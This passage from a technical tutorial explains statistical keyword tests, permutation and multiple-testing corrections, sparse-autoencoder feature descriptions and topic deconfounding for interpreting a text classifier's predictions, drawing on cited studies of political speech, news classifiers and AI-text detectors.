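Using general English as the baseline lowers the score of "the" but barely changes the score of "invoice". This favours topical vocabulary, which is useful for describing what a set of texts is about but less useful here.

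Analysts also need to choose the size of the prior deliberately. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) sets each $\alpha_w$ to the word's full count in the background, so the prior grows with the collection. With a background of a million words, the prior would have twenty times the weight of a 50,000-word group. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) uses the background only to set each word's share of the prior, and sets the prior's strength separately.

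Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which requires much more computation but sets the difference for most words to exactly zero, leaving a short list of words that differ. They tested this prior on senators' speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference, and found only a few differences, all very small. An analyst can run the same kind of check on groups of emails that shouldn't differ.

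"Fightin' Words" rejects training a classifier to predict party from words, partly because a senator's party affects the choice of words rather than the reverse. That objection doesn't apply to a sequence model, which computes its score from the words, so a regression that predicts the score from all the word counts at once is a reasonable supplement. If other words already explain a word's association with the score, the regression can give that word little weight. However, the weights become unstable when words nearly always occur together.

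### Log-likelihood and chi-squared

Most keyword software uses one of two older tests. Both start from a table with four cells: the word and all other words, in each of the two groups. The expected count $E$ in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of words. With $O$ for the observed count, *common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, a guide to the formulas in the text-analysis program AntConc, gives the log-likelihood statistic, also called G-squared, and the chi-squared statistic as

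$$
G^2=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E},\qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}
$$

"Invoice" occurs 750 times in two groups of equal size, so its expected count is 375 in each. Comparing the actual counts with the expected ones gives a G-squared of 291 and a chi-squared of 272. For a table of this size, the square root of either statistic is comparable to the absolute value of a z-score. For "invoice", the square roots are 17.1 and 16.5, and the z-score is 15.3. For "immediately", the square roots are 5.6 and 5.5, and the z-score is 5.2. Monroe and colleagues also found that chi-squared and the z-score gave almost exactly the same selection and ranking of the Senate words. Neither older test shows which group uses the word more, so the analyst also has to look at the counts.

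The tests give different results for rare words. "Subpoena" has a G-squared of 5.5 and a chi-squared of 4.0, both above the usual 5 percent cut-off of 3.84. But if each of its four occurrences were equally likely to fall in either group, all four would fall in the same group one time in eight. These two older tests overstate how surprising the difference is, while the z-score with a tiny prior understates it. G-squared is 55 for the word that occurs 40 times in one group and never in the other, so it detects the difference that the z-score misses.

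In *Modelling Creativity*, Jordanous and Keller (2016) used G-squared to compare 30 academic papers about creativity with 60 papers on other subjects. They kept words that scored at least 10.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001, and occurred at least five times. They then removed proper nouns and odd character sequences by hand. This left 694 words, with "thinking", "process" and "innovation" at the top.

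G-squared measures how much evidence there is that a difference exists, as CASS's *Log Ratio* points out, so a high value doesn't mean the difference is large. If the analyst collected twice as many emails and every count doubled, G-squared would double too, while the log-odds ratio would hardly change. The z-score also grows with the amount of text, by a factor of about 1.4 for each doubling.

Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, recommends filtering words by significance and then ranking the rest by the size of the difference. The log ratio, the base-2 logarithm of one group's rate divided by the other's, is a convenient measure of that size. It is 2.0 for "invoice", which is four times as frequent in the high-scoring emails, and 1.6 for "immediately". UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator* replaces a count of zero with 0.5, which would give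 "subpoena" a log ratio of 3.0. The significance filter is meant to remove such words before the ranking.

### Words that cluster within documents

All the tests so far treat the 50,000 words in a group as 50,000 independent draws. But words tend to recur within a text. An email that mentions an invoice once, for example, will probably mention it again. The counts therefore vary more by chance than the tests assume, so differences between the groups look more significant than they are.

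Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an extreme example from British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women, and the G-squared and chi-squared tests both give p-values below 0.0001. But the name appears in only five of the 409 texts, and all 408 occurrences in books by men come from one text. A bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws whole texts at random from each group to see how much the frequencies vary, gives a p-value of 0.78.

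Common words have the same problem. Men used "I" slightly more often than women, 17,482 times per million words against 16,864. By the chi-squared test, this was overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the bootstrap test gave a probability of 0.52. "Back", "down", "out" and "up" also came out as typical of men under chi-squared. Lijffijt and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake this for a finding about men's interest in space and direction.

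To check the tests, they divided 400 texts at random into two groups of 200, so that any difference was due to chance. They repeated this 500 times for 3,302 words. If a test works, 5 percent of its probabilities should fall below 0.05, 10 percent below 0.10, and so on. Chi-squared failed to produce this pattern for 57.6 percent of the words, G-squared for 65 percent, and the bootstrap for 3.6 percent. When they instead assigned individual words to the groups at random, breaking up the texts, the excess of low probabilities disappeared for chi-squared and nearly disappeared for G-squared, so the cause was the clustering of words within texts.

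A stricter cut-off can't fix this, because some words cluster much more than others. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) studies repetition with the Dirichlet-multinomial model, which gives each document its own word probabilities, drawn from a shared distribution. For documents of $n$ words, this multiplies the variance of each word's count by $(n+a)/(1+a)$, where a smaller $a$ means more repetition. If $a$ were 50, the variance for 100-word emails would be 2.9 times as large, and the z-score for "invoice" would fall from 15.3 to 8.9. But the factor is the same for every word, so the model still corrects too little for names like "Matilda".

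#### Counting documents

A simple remedy is to count emails instead of occurrences. Suppose "invoice" occurs three times in each email that mentions it, so it appears in 200 high-scoring and 50 low-scoring emails, while every occurrence of "immediately" is in a different email. With these email counts in the log-odds calculation, the z-score for "invoice" falls from 15.3 to 10.3, and the one for "immediately" rises from 5.2 to 5.6. "Invoice" still ranks first, but much of its lead came from repetition. AntConc can also compare groups this way, using the number of texts that contain a word in the G-squared formula.

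Document counts ignore how often a word occurs within each text, which can matter if the model responds to repetition. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, keeps some of this information. It ranks all the texts by how often they use the word and checks whether one group tends to have higher ranks. *Comparing Corpora* (Kilgarriff, 2001) proposed the test for finding keywords. In 100-word emails, most words occur once or not at all, so the result will usually be close to that of a document count.

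#### Measuring dispersion

Dispersion measures describe how evenly a word is spread through a collection. Lijffijt and colleagues use

$$
DP_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i-v_i|}{1-\min_i s_i}
$$

where $s_i$ is text $i$'s share of all the words in the collection and $v_i$ is its share of the occurrences of the word under study. A value of 0 means that the word is spread exactly in proportion to text length, and 1 means that it occurs only in the shortest text. The measure was 0.09 for "the" in the fiction texts and 0.29 for "her".

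Short texts make a word's dispersion harder to interpret. If the 90 occurrences of "immediately" are in 90 different emails, its dispersion is 0.82, the lowest possible for a word this rare in 500 emails. If they are in six emails, fifteen in each, it is 0.99. Dispersion values are therefore comparable only between words of similar frequency. They are useful for spotting suspicious words, but they don't give the probability of the difference between the groups.

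#### Shuffling whole documents

A permutation test does give that probability, and it works with any of the statistics above. For the emails, Mildenberger's procedure is:

1. Calculate the chosen statistic for every word, using the real groups.
2. Pool the 1,000 emails and randomly assign 500 to each group, keeping every email whole.
3. Recalculate the statistic for every word.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times.

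If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number in which a word's statistic was at least as high as in the real groups, the one-sided probability is

$$
p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}
$$

For a two-sided test, the analyst also calculates the probability of a statistic at least as low as the real one, then doubles the smaller of the two probabilities. A word that clusters in a few emails will show large differences in many shuffles, so it needs a larger real difference to be statistically significant.

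Mildenberger tried this on 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates, comparing 1991–2000 with 2001–2010. The standard G-squared test marked about 40 percent of the 193,170 different words as significant at the 5 percent level. After he shuffled the transcripts at random, so that no real differences remained, the standard test usually still marked far more than 5 percent of the words, while the permutation test mostly did not.

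Shuffling emails assumes that the emails are independent and that the two groups contain similar kinds of text of similar length. Ten emails from one customer aren't independent, but keeping one email per customer avoids this problem. Another check is to remove the heaviest users of a word and test again. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that the monthly share of podcast episodes containing "delve" rose after ChatGPT's release. The rise was essentially unchanged when they removed the channels that used the word most.

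### Thousands of tests at once

Even a perfectly calibrated test will produce false discoveries if the analyst runs it often enough. Testing 8,000 words at a 5 percent cut-off could produce up to about 400 false discoveries by chance alone. This problem is easy to overlook because, as McEnery and Hardie (2012) note, keyword programs run the tests behind the scenes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. For 8,000 words, it lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.00000625, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.5 in either direction. "Immediately" still passes, with a z-score of 5.2. The correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 percent, but it can discard many real differences.

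A few false candidates are acceptable when the goal is a list of words to test further. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries on the list. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. For the hundredth word out of 8,000, the limit is 0.000625. The procedure then finds the last probability that is no greater than its limit, and every word up to that point passes. Lijffijt and colleagues used this procedure with the bootstrap and found 74 very common words that differed between male and female authors.

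Neither correction fixes probabilities that are wrong to begin with. "Matilda" would remain significant after almost any correction if the analyst started from its chi-squared result, so the test has to allow for clustering before the analyst adjusts for the number of words tested.

Combining Bonferroni with shuffling takes a lot of computation, since the smallest two-sided probability that N shuffles can give is 2/(N + 1). Reaching 0.00000625 takes about 320,000 shuffles. Mildenberger suggests a short run on all the words, followed by a longer run on only those with low probabilities. Another method needs only a thousand or so shuffles and records the largest z-score, ignoring sign, among all the words in each shuffle. If a word's real z-score, also ignoring sign, is larger than 95 percent of these maximums, it passes a test that already accounts for all 8,000 words.

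### Two-word and three-word phrases

The same formulas work for phrases if the analyst counts each sequence of two or three neighbouring words as one item. A 100-word email contains 99 two-word sequences and 98 three-word sequences, so the totals per group become 49,500 and 49,000. The analyst should test each length separately and correct for the total number of tests.

Suppose "by" occurs 400 times in the high-scoring emails and 360 times in the low-scoring ones, for a z-score of 1.5. "Tomorrow" occurs 80 and 40 times, for a z-score of 3.6, and "by tomorrow" occurs 45 and 5 times, for a z-score of 4.7. An analyst who tested only single words would miss "by" and might underestimate "tomorrow", although the phrase "by tomorrow" separates the groups better than either word.

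A phrase can also score highly only because one of its words does. "Invoice number" will probably be on the list whether or not "number" adds anything. To check, the analyst can take only the occurrences of the more distinctive word and compare how often the other word accompanies it in each group. In "by tomorrow", the combination does add something, because "by" comes before "tomorrow" in 45 of 80 cases (56 percent) in the high-scoring group but only 5 of 40 (13 percent) in the low-scoring group.

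Longer phrases are rarer, which makes their counts less reliable, and there are many more of them to test. For example, requiring a phrase to appear in at least ten of the 1,000 emails removes most of them. The requirement should use the combined count for both groups, because a separate minimum for each group would exclude phrases that are common in one and absent from the other.

### Repeating the test on a second dataset

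To catch words specific to one collection, the analyst can make the shortlist from this year's emails, then test only those words on last year's. With 40 words on the shortlist, the Bonferroni cut-off is a z-score of about 3.2 rather than 4.5, so the second test can detect smaller differences.

With two datasets available from the start, another option is to rank words by the lower of their two z-scores. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, did this while studying an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before each action, a second model predicted what the action would lead to, and the agent could then keep the action or change it. The team compared the predictions that led to a change with those that didn't, using the log-odds z-score with a small constant prior. One benchmark, WebArena-Lite, involved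 using websites, and the other, ScienceWorld, involved simulated school science experiments. The five highest-ranked words were:

| Word | z-score, websites | z-score, science | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| without | 34.6 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| remains | 42.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| description | 29.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| however | 15.7 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| fails | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.7 |

Words are ranked by the lower of their two z-scores. "Fails" has the highest z-score of any word in the science tasks but ranks only fifth because its score in the website tasks is much lower. Averaging the two scores would have put it second. Using the lower score is a good way to find words that matter in both settings, but it will miss a word that matters a great deal in only one.

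The z-scores are probably too high, because the test treated every word as independent and predictions from successive steps of the same task are likely to share vocabulary. This problem affects both benchmarks, so using two doesn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues took the list as a sign that the agent changes course when the prediction warns of failure or lack of progress. That fits "fails" and "remains" better than "description". They then had a language model classify 400 predictions from each group, and it found warnings of failure in 76.8 percent of those that led to a change and 29.0 percent of those that didn't. In a further experiment, the agent performed nearly as well with only the warnings as with every prediction, and clearly worse with only the predictions that had no warnings. This supports the idea that warnings are the useful part of the predictions, but the team didn't test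 whether replacing "remains" or "without" in a prediction would change what the agent does.

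## Describing differences that single words miss

Three impatient customers might write "this is my third message", "still no reply" and "I've been more than patient". These phrases share no distinctive word, and each may be too rare to pass a test on its own. Word counts also miss structure, such as a polite opening followed by an ultimatum, and they can't capture a writer's attitude to a subject. For example, earlier research on US congressional speeches linked the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that this doesn't show whether the speakers were praising or attacking the companies. Their method, HypotheSAEs, produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

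The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) produces similar descriptions of chatbot replies. One is that the reply politely offers further help, often in its last line. A chatbot can word this offer in dozens of ways.

### Turning texts into features

HypotheSAEs first uses a ready-made OpenAI model to turn each whole text into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 numbers. The three impatient emails should have similar vectors even though their words differ. But a single number in these vectors rarely corresponds to one idea.

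A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a few active features out of many. For an embedding $e$, it computes

$$
z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}
$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat e$ as close as possible to $e$, without labels. A large collection of texts contains many ideas but each text contains only a few, so allowing only $k$ active features per text often produces features that each match a single idea.

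The analyst chooses $k$ and the total number of features. A small set of features for restaurant reviews might include one for price, while a larger set might separate high prices from low ones. Movva and colleagues used 1,024 features, 32 of them active at a time, for 200,000 restaurant reviews.

If the analyst already suspects that deadlines matter, it is simpler to have a language model mark the emails that contain one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts chosen in advance. They argue that autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts the researcher couldn't have specified.

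### Selecting, naming and testing them

HypotheSAEs then uses a Lasso regression to select the features that best predict the target, such as a review's star rating. With $y$ for the target values, $Z$ for the table of activations and $N$ for the number of texts, the regression chooses weights $\beta$ that minimize

$$
\frac{1}{N}\lVert y-Z\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1
$$

The second term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which makes most weights exactly zero. The program adjusts $\lambda$ until the desired number of features remains, usually 20.

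To name a feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes what only the strong ones contain. It does this three times with different samples. The smaller GPT-4o-mini then marks 200 texts according to each description, and the program keeps the description with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of marked texts that activate the feature strongly) with recall (the share of strongly activating texts that were marked).

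The choice of description matters a great deal. For one feature of the restaurant reviews, the best of ten candidate descriptions, about disputes over billing or refunds, explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings on new reviews. The worst, about management responding to a complaint, explained 0.3 percent.

Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $S$ be the difference in the average target, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

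$$
|S_{\text{description}}-S_{\text{feature}}|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\text{share without description},\ \text{share without feature})}
$$

Suppose a feature is active in 5 percent of emails, its description fits 5 percent, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. If the average target is 0.30 higher for emails with the feature, it must be at least 0.19 higher for emails that fit the description. With precision and recall of 0.75, the guaranteed difference falls to 0.04. Precision and recall are measured over the whole collection, so a good F1 score on 200 selected texts doesn't establish them.

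The final test therefore uses new texts and leaves out the autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini marks which descriptions fit each text. A regression on all 20 descriptions then tests, with a Bonferroni correction, whether each one still predicts the target.

| Texts | Target | Description that predicts a higher value | Description that predicts a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of headlines for the same article | More clicks | mentions being surprised or shocked | asks the reader a question |
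| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | mentions plans to return | mentions food poisoning |
| Congressional speeches, 2005–07 | Republican speaker | discusses illegal immigration | criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy |

Across the three datasets, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. The team also tested two collections with known answers, Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills, where the target was whether a text belonged to certain topics. HypotheSAEs outperformed the other methods in eight of nine comparisons. In a test with five Wikipedia topics, it recovered two exactly, and its descriptions of the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad.

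A regression predicting a speaker's party from 300 partisan phrases from earlier research had an AUC of 0.61, meaning it would score a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one 61 percent of the time. Adding 33 descriptions from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74. A newly fitted word model might have done better than the 300 phrases, so this gain may overstate what word counts miss. But 28 of the 33 descriptions still predicted party after the regression accounted for the phrases.

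Some descriptions were less informative. For example, one of the strongest signs of a Republican was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects who was running the proceedings rather than what the parties believed.

A collection of 10,000 emails is fairly small for this method. On about 14,000 headlines, the autoencoder's features predicted clicks noticeably worse than the original embeddings did, and making the autoencoder larger didn't help. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, instead uses an autoencoder already trained on a language model's activations, which works with datasets of several hundred texts. Ready-made feature descriptions usually fit new kinds of text poorly, so Carlson generates new ones from the texts under study.

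### Explaining a model rather than a dataset

HypotheSAEs explains what predicts a target in a dataset. To explain the urgency model, the analyst has to use the model's score as the target instead of the staff's labels, and train the autoencoder on the LSTM's hidden states instead of OpenAI's embeddings. An outside embedding might represent sarcasm, for example, and sarcasm might predict the score even if the LSTM can't detect it.

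With the LSTM's last hidden state $h_T$, the analyst can also calculate how each feature contributes to the score. Write $d_j$ for the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to feature $j$, $w$ for the final layer's weights for "urgent", and $r$ for the part of $h_T$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Then

$$
f(x)=\sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot r+\text{constant}
$$

If a "courier" feature has an activation of 3 and $w\cdot d_j$ is 0.4, the feature adds 1.2 to the score. If $w\cdot d_j$ is zero, the hidden state represents couriers but the final layer does not use that feature. A large $w\cdot r$ means that the features omit much of what determines the score. These values do not predict the effect of editing the email, since replacing one word can change many features.

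Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, made both changes for a transformer that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features, eight of them active per token, on the model's 768-number vectors for individual tokens. Their tool, SAEfarer, counts a feature as active in an article if any token activates it, and ranks features by the model's predictions and errors on the articles where they are active. A user could ask, for instance, which features are most often active in Sci/Tech articles that the model mislabels as Business.

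The features the team found included sports statistics, Nintendo consoles, hostages, and emotions about finance. The model confidently predicted Sports for articles that activated the sports-statistics feature, at any activation strength. The association is sensible, but the team didn't remove the statistics to see whether the prediction changed, and they say their rankings show correlation rather than cause. A high rank can also come from very few articles, so it is important to check how often the feature is active, which the tool displays.

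Five doctoral students who study interpretability each spent half an hour exploring the news model. They generally found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning. When they pasted a short passage into the tool, a feature's activation didn't always match its activation in the full article, because words outside the passage also affect it. For the same reason, an analyst who reads only the most active phrase in an email can misjudge what a feature responds to.

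### A detector of AI-written text

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from named features. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to distinguish human from AI-written text. They then trained autoencoders on its activations at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text.

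Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named the features. To check a name, it read 50 text snippets and used the name to predict how strongly each one activated the feature. The team kept features whose predicted and actual activations had a rank correlation above 0.7. A logistic regression with a Lasso penalty then used the remaining features to classify texts. On average, about 42 features contributed to the result for a text.

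The team also built a version from the activations of ordinary Gemma, which had no training as a detector. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

| Classifier | Texts like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features from that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features from ordinary Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
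| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

The classifier built from the detector's features closely matched the detector on familiar texts and had the same weakness on the COLING test set. This is expected if the features captured what the detector uses, although similar totals don't prove that the two make mistakes on the same texts. The classifier fell further behind the detector when the team allowed only 5 percent of human texts to be wrongly flagged as AI. Under that limit, it caught 64.5 percent of the AI texts in RAID, compared with 74.9 percent for the detector.

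The version built from ordinary Gemma generalized much better to the COLING test set, but it is a different classifier, so it doesn't explain the trained detector. Even the version built from the detector's features was trained on the true labels rather than the detector's scores, so it is closer to a readable replacement for the detector than an explanation of it.

The features themselves were often surprisingly simple. These were among the most influential for academic peer reviews:

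| Feature | Evidence for | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold section headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" as a direction to look elsewhere | Human | 42,744 | 755 |

A keyword test would have found "thorough" easily but handled "see" less well, because it can't distinguish "see Section 3" from "I see no reason". All the classifiers the team trained on peer reviews were nearly perfect, including the one based on grammar and punctuation, which suggests that the dataset contains easy shortcuts. On general text, the top features from ordinary Gemma's original autoencoders were mostly signs of topic or source, such as HTML code and software licences.

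Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the features drive the predictions. They had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time, then compared the change in AI score with the change from setting that feature to zero inside the classifier. For the version built from the trained detector, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on general text. This is good evidence that features with larger effects inside the classifier usually have larger effects when removed from the text, but the rewrites were not precise. For a feature described as capitalized words, setting it to zero lowered the AI score by 0.23 on average, while rewriting lowered it by 1.60. Removing capitalized words probably changed much else in the text.

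In another test, Gemini tried to make AI-written texts pass as human. When it was simply asked to make the text sound more human, it succeeded at most 8.7 percent of the time. When it was given a list of the most influential features and three rounds of rewriting, it succeeded with 97 percent of Llama's peer reviews, as judged by the version built from the trained detector. But the list also included the passages that activated each feature most, so Gemini may have succeeded by changing those passages even where the features' names were inaccurate.

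### When a name fits only part of a feature

Names based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. In the news classifier, one feature activated most strongly on articles about nuclear weapons, but also weakly on articles about international conflict in general. Another responded most to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. When Movva and colleagues used only the strongest tenth of the examples for Wikipedia, they got names such as "articles about Napoleon" for features that responded to European leaders generally.

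Names can also be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the name "the word Tom" will pass every check on that data and still be wrong about other texts. In an informal check of some of their features, about half the names fit almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An analyst can catch many of these errors by testing a name on emails that activate the feature weakly and on new emails that fit the name but come from a different source.

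Even a perfect name for a feature doesn't show that the feature drives the score, because topic can confound a described feature just as it can confound "courier". Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite a similar case in politics, where talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. They modify HypotheSAEs to look for features that predict the target within groups of similar texts, such as speeches on the same policy area.

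## Separating the topic of a text from the features the model uses

Suppose that of the 500 emails with the highest urgency scores, 400 are about billing and 100 are about delivery, and that these proportions are reversed in the 500 with the lowest scores. Words that people use mainly when writing about bills will then be more frequent in the high-scoring emails. "Invoice" had the highest z-score in the keyword test, and the difference in topics could account for that entire score.

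### Comparing billing emails with billing emails

To check this, the analyst splits both groups by topic and counts again:

| Emails | "Invoice", top | "Invoice", bottom | "Immediately", top | "Immediately", bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 600 in 400 emails | 150 in 100 emails | 72 | 6 |
| Delivery | 0 in 100 emails | 0 in 400 emails | 18 | 24 |

Billing emails contain "invoice" 1.5 times on average in both the top and bottom groups, so the word's log-odds ratio within billing is zero. "Immediately" occurs 0.18 times per email in the top group and 0.06 times in the bottom group, for both billing and delivery emails. Its log-odds ratio is therefore 1.10 within each topic, the same as before the split.

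The split reduces precision somewhat, because the low-scoring billing emails contain "immediately" only six times. Combining the ratios from the two topics, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a z-score of 4.4 instead of 5.2, just below the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.5 for 8,000 words. The analyst can avoid most of this loss by selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring emails within each topic. With 250 billing and 250 delivery emails at each end, and the same word rates, the z-score would be 5.2 again.

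### Topic words that the model does use

The zero for "invoice" doesn't prove that the LSTM ignores the word. The LSTM receives only the text, with no topic label, so something in the text of billing emails must be raising their scores, and it could be "invoice". Comparing billing emails only with each other removes the difference in scores between topics, including any part of it that the word causes.

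How informative the zero is depends on how many billing emails contain the word. If half of them contain "invoice" and the LSTM adds to the score whenever it appears, the high-scoring billing emails should contain it more often than the low-scoring ones, other things being equal. A zero would then be evidence that the word doesn't raise the score. If nearly every billing email contains "invoice", the comparison would give zero whether the word added three points to the score or none.

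Models do use topic words. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained an LSTM to identify the native language of Reddit users from their English posts, using about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe by speakers of ten languages. A log-odds test on these posts linked words such as "helsinki" and "sauna" to Finnish, and "athens" and "syriza" to Greek. These words are topical, since people write about their own countries. When the team masked the 20 words most strongly associated with each language, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 52.5 to 32.8 percent. Part of that drop may have occurred because masked text was unfamiliar to the model, since a classifier trained on masked posts reached 38.7 percent. Even so, the LSTM clearly used topical words such as country names.

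The country names get in the way of studying how Finns write English, but they are most of the explanation for the classifier's predictions. These two aims are easy to confuse. *StyLEx* (Hayati, Park and colleagues, 2022) faults an attribution method for marking "performances" as important to a sentiment classifier when human readers had chosen "top" and "notch". If the classifier does respond to "performances", the attribution is correct and the classifier is at fault.

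The analyst should therefore keep two lists of candidate words. The first is for words like "immediately", which are still associated with the model's predictions when emails on the same topic are compared, so topic alone can't explain the association. The second is for words like "invoice", whose association topic alone could explain. The model may still use these words, but the analyst can only find out by editing the emails.

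### What the comparison assumes

The same idea works in the other direction, by comparing the scores of emails with and without a word. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, describe the standard adjustment: take the difference within each group of similar texts, then average over the groups. For topics $c$ that make up shares $P(c)$ of the emails, this is

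$$\text{adjusted difference}=\sum_c P(c)\left(\bar f_{c,\,\text{with}}-\bar f_{c,\,\text{without}}\right)$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score. If "immediately" goes with a score 0.8 higher among billing emails and 0.4 higher among delivery emails, and the topics are equally common, the adjusted difference is 0.6. This version uses all 10,000 emails.

That number measures the effect of the word only if every topic includes emails with the word and emails without it, a condition called overlap. "Courier" probably fails this condition, because hardly anyone writes it in an email about a bill. A second condition is that nothing else within a topic both accompanies the word and changes the score. This is a strong assumption here, since people who write "immediately" may also mention deadlines, which could confound the estimate even among emails on the same topic.

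The topic labels also have to be accurate, and fairly small errors do a lot of damage. Suppose a program labels the topics and gets 10 percent of each kind wrong. The "delivery" emails at the top then include 40 that are really about billing, while those at the bottom include only 10. "Invoice" now seems eleven times as frequent in high-scoring delivery emails as in low-scoring ones. The combined results are:

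| Comparison | "Invoice": log-odds ratio | "Invoice": z-score | "Immediately": log-odds ratio | "Immediately": z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails together | 1.40 | 15.3 | 1.10 | 5.2 |
| Within topics, correct labels | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 4.4 |
| Within topics, 10 percent wrong | 0.55 | 6.1 | 1.10 | 4.7 |

With these labels, "invoice" again outranks "immediately", although the analyst has apparently controlled for topic.

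Errors in measuring the feature are less harmful. If a classifier marks which emails are polite, its mistakes shrink the estimated effect of politeness without reversing it. Pryzant, Card and colleagues prove this for a classifier that does better than chance, as long as the effect has the same direction in all texts and the analyst has adjusted for the confounding parts of the text. They also show that without this adjustment, the error in the estimated effect can be arbitrarily large.

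Narrower topics remove more confounding but leave fewer emails in each comparison. "Billing" covers both refunds and failed payments, which probably differ in urgency and vocabulary. But if a label is so narrow that it amounts to "emails that mention an invoice", every email in the topic contains the word "invoice", and the analyst can't learn how the word affects the prediction by comparing them.

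### Matched pairs

The analyst can compare pairs of texts on the same topic instead of labelling topics. In *The effect of wording on message propagation*, Tan, Lee and Pang (2014) paired tweets in which the same author linked to the same web page in different words, and tested whether the wording could predict which tweet people would share more. Using the same link keeps the topic nearly constant, and using the same author removes differences such as fame.

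For the urgency model, a pair could be two emails from one customer about the same order, with different scores. Suppose "immediately" appears only in the higher-scoring email in 48 pairs and only in the lower-scoring one in 16. If the word had no connection with the score, it would be equally likely to appear in either email in each of these 64 pairs. The difference between the two counts, 32, is four times the standard deviation expected by chance.

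Comparing pairs of emails avoids the need for topic labels, but the two emails can still differ in more than one word. A customer's second email about an order is more likely than the first to contain "still waiting" as well as "immediately". Customers who write twice may also differ from other customers, so a result from pairs might not hold for emails in general.

### Regression on residuals

Regression can adjust for several confounds at once, including numerical ones such as the length of an email. When topic is the only confound, the analyst subtracts the topic's average score from each email's score, and the topic's average count of each word from the email's count of that word. If billing emails average a score of 1.2, a billing email that scores 2.1 has a residual of 0.9. Regressing the score residuals on the word-count residuals then estimates each word's association with the score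 within topics.

An analyst needs to remove the effect of topic from both the model's scores and the word's presence. Suppose a word appears in 90 percent of billing emails and 10 percent of delivery emails, and the topics are equally common. The variance of the word's presence is 0.25 overall but only 0.09 within topics. An analyst who removed topic only from the scores would recover just 36 percent (0.09/0.25) of the word's within-topic association with them.

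This method assumes that topic shifts the score by a fixed amount and that a word has the same effect in every topic. It also gives unstable weights when words nearly always occur together.

### Deconfounded lexicon induction

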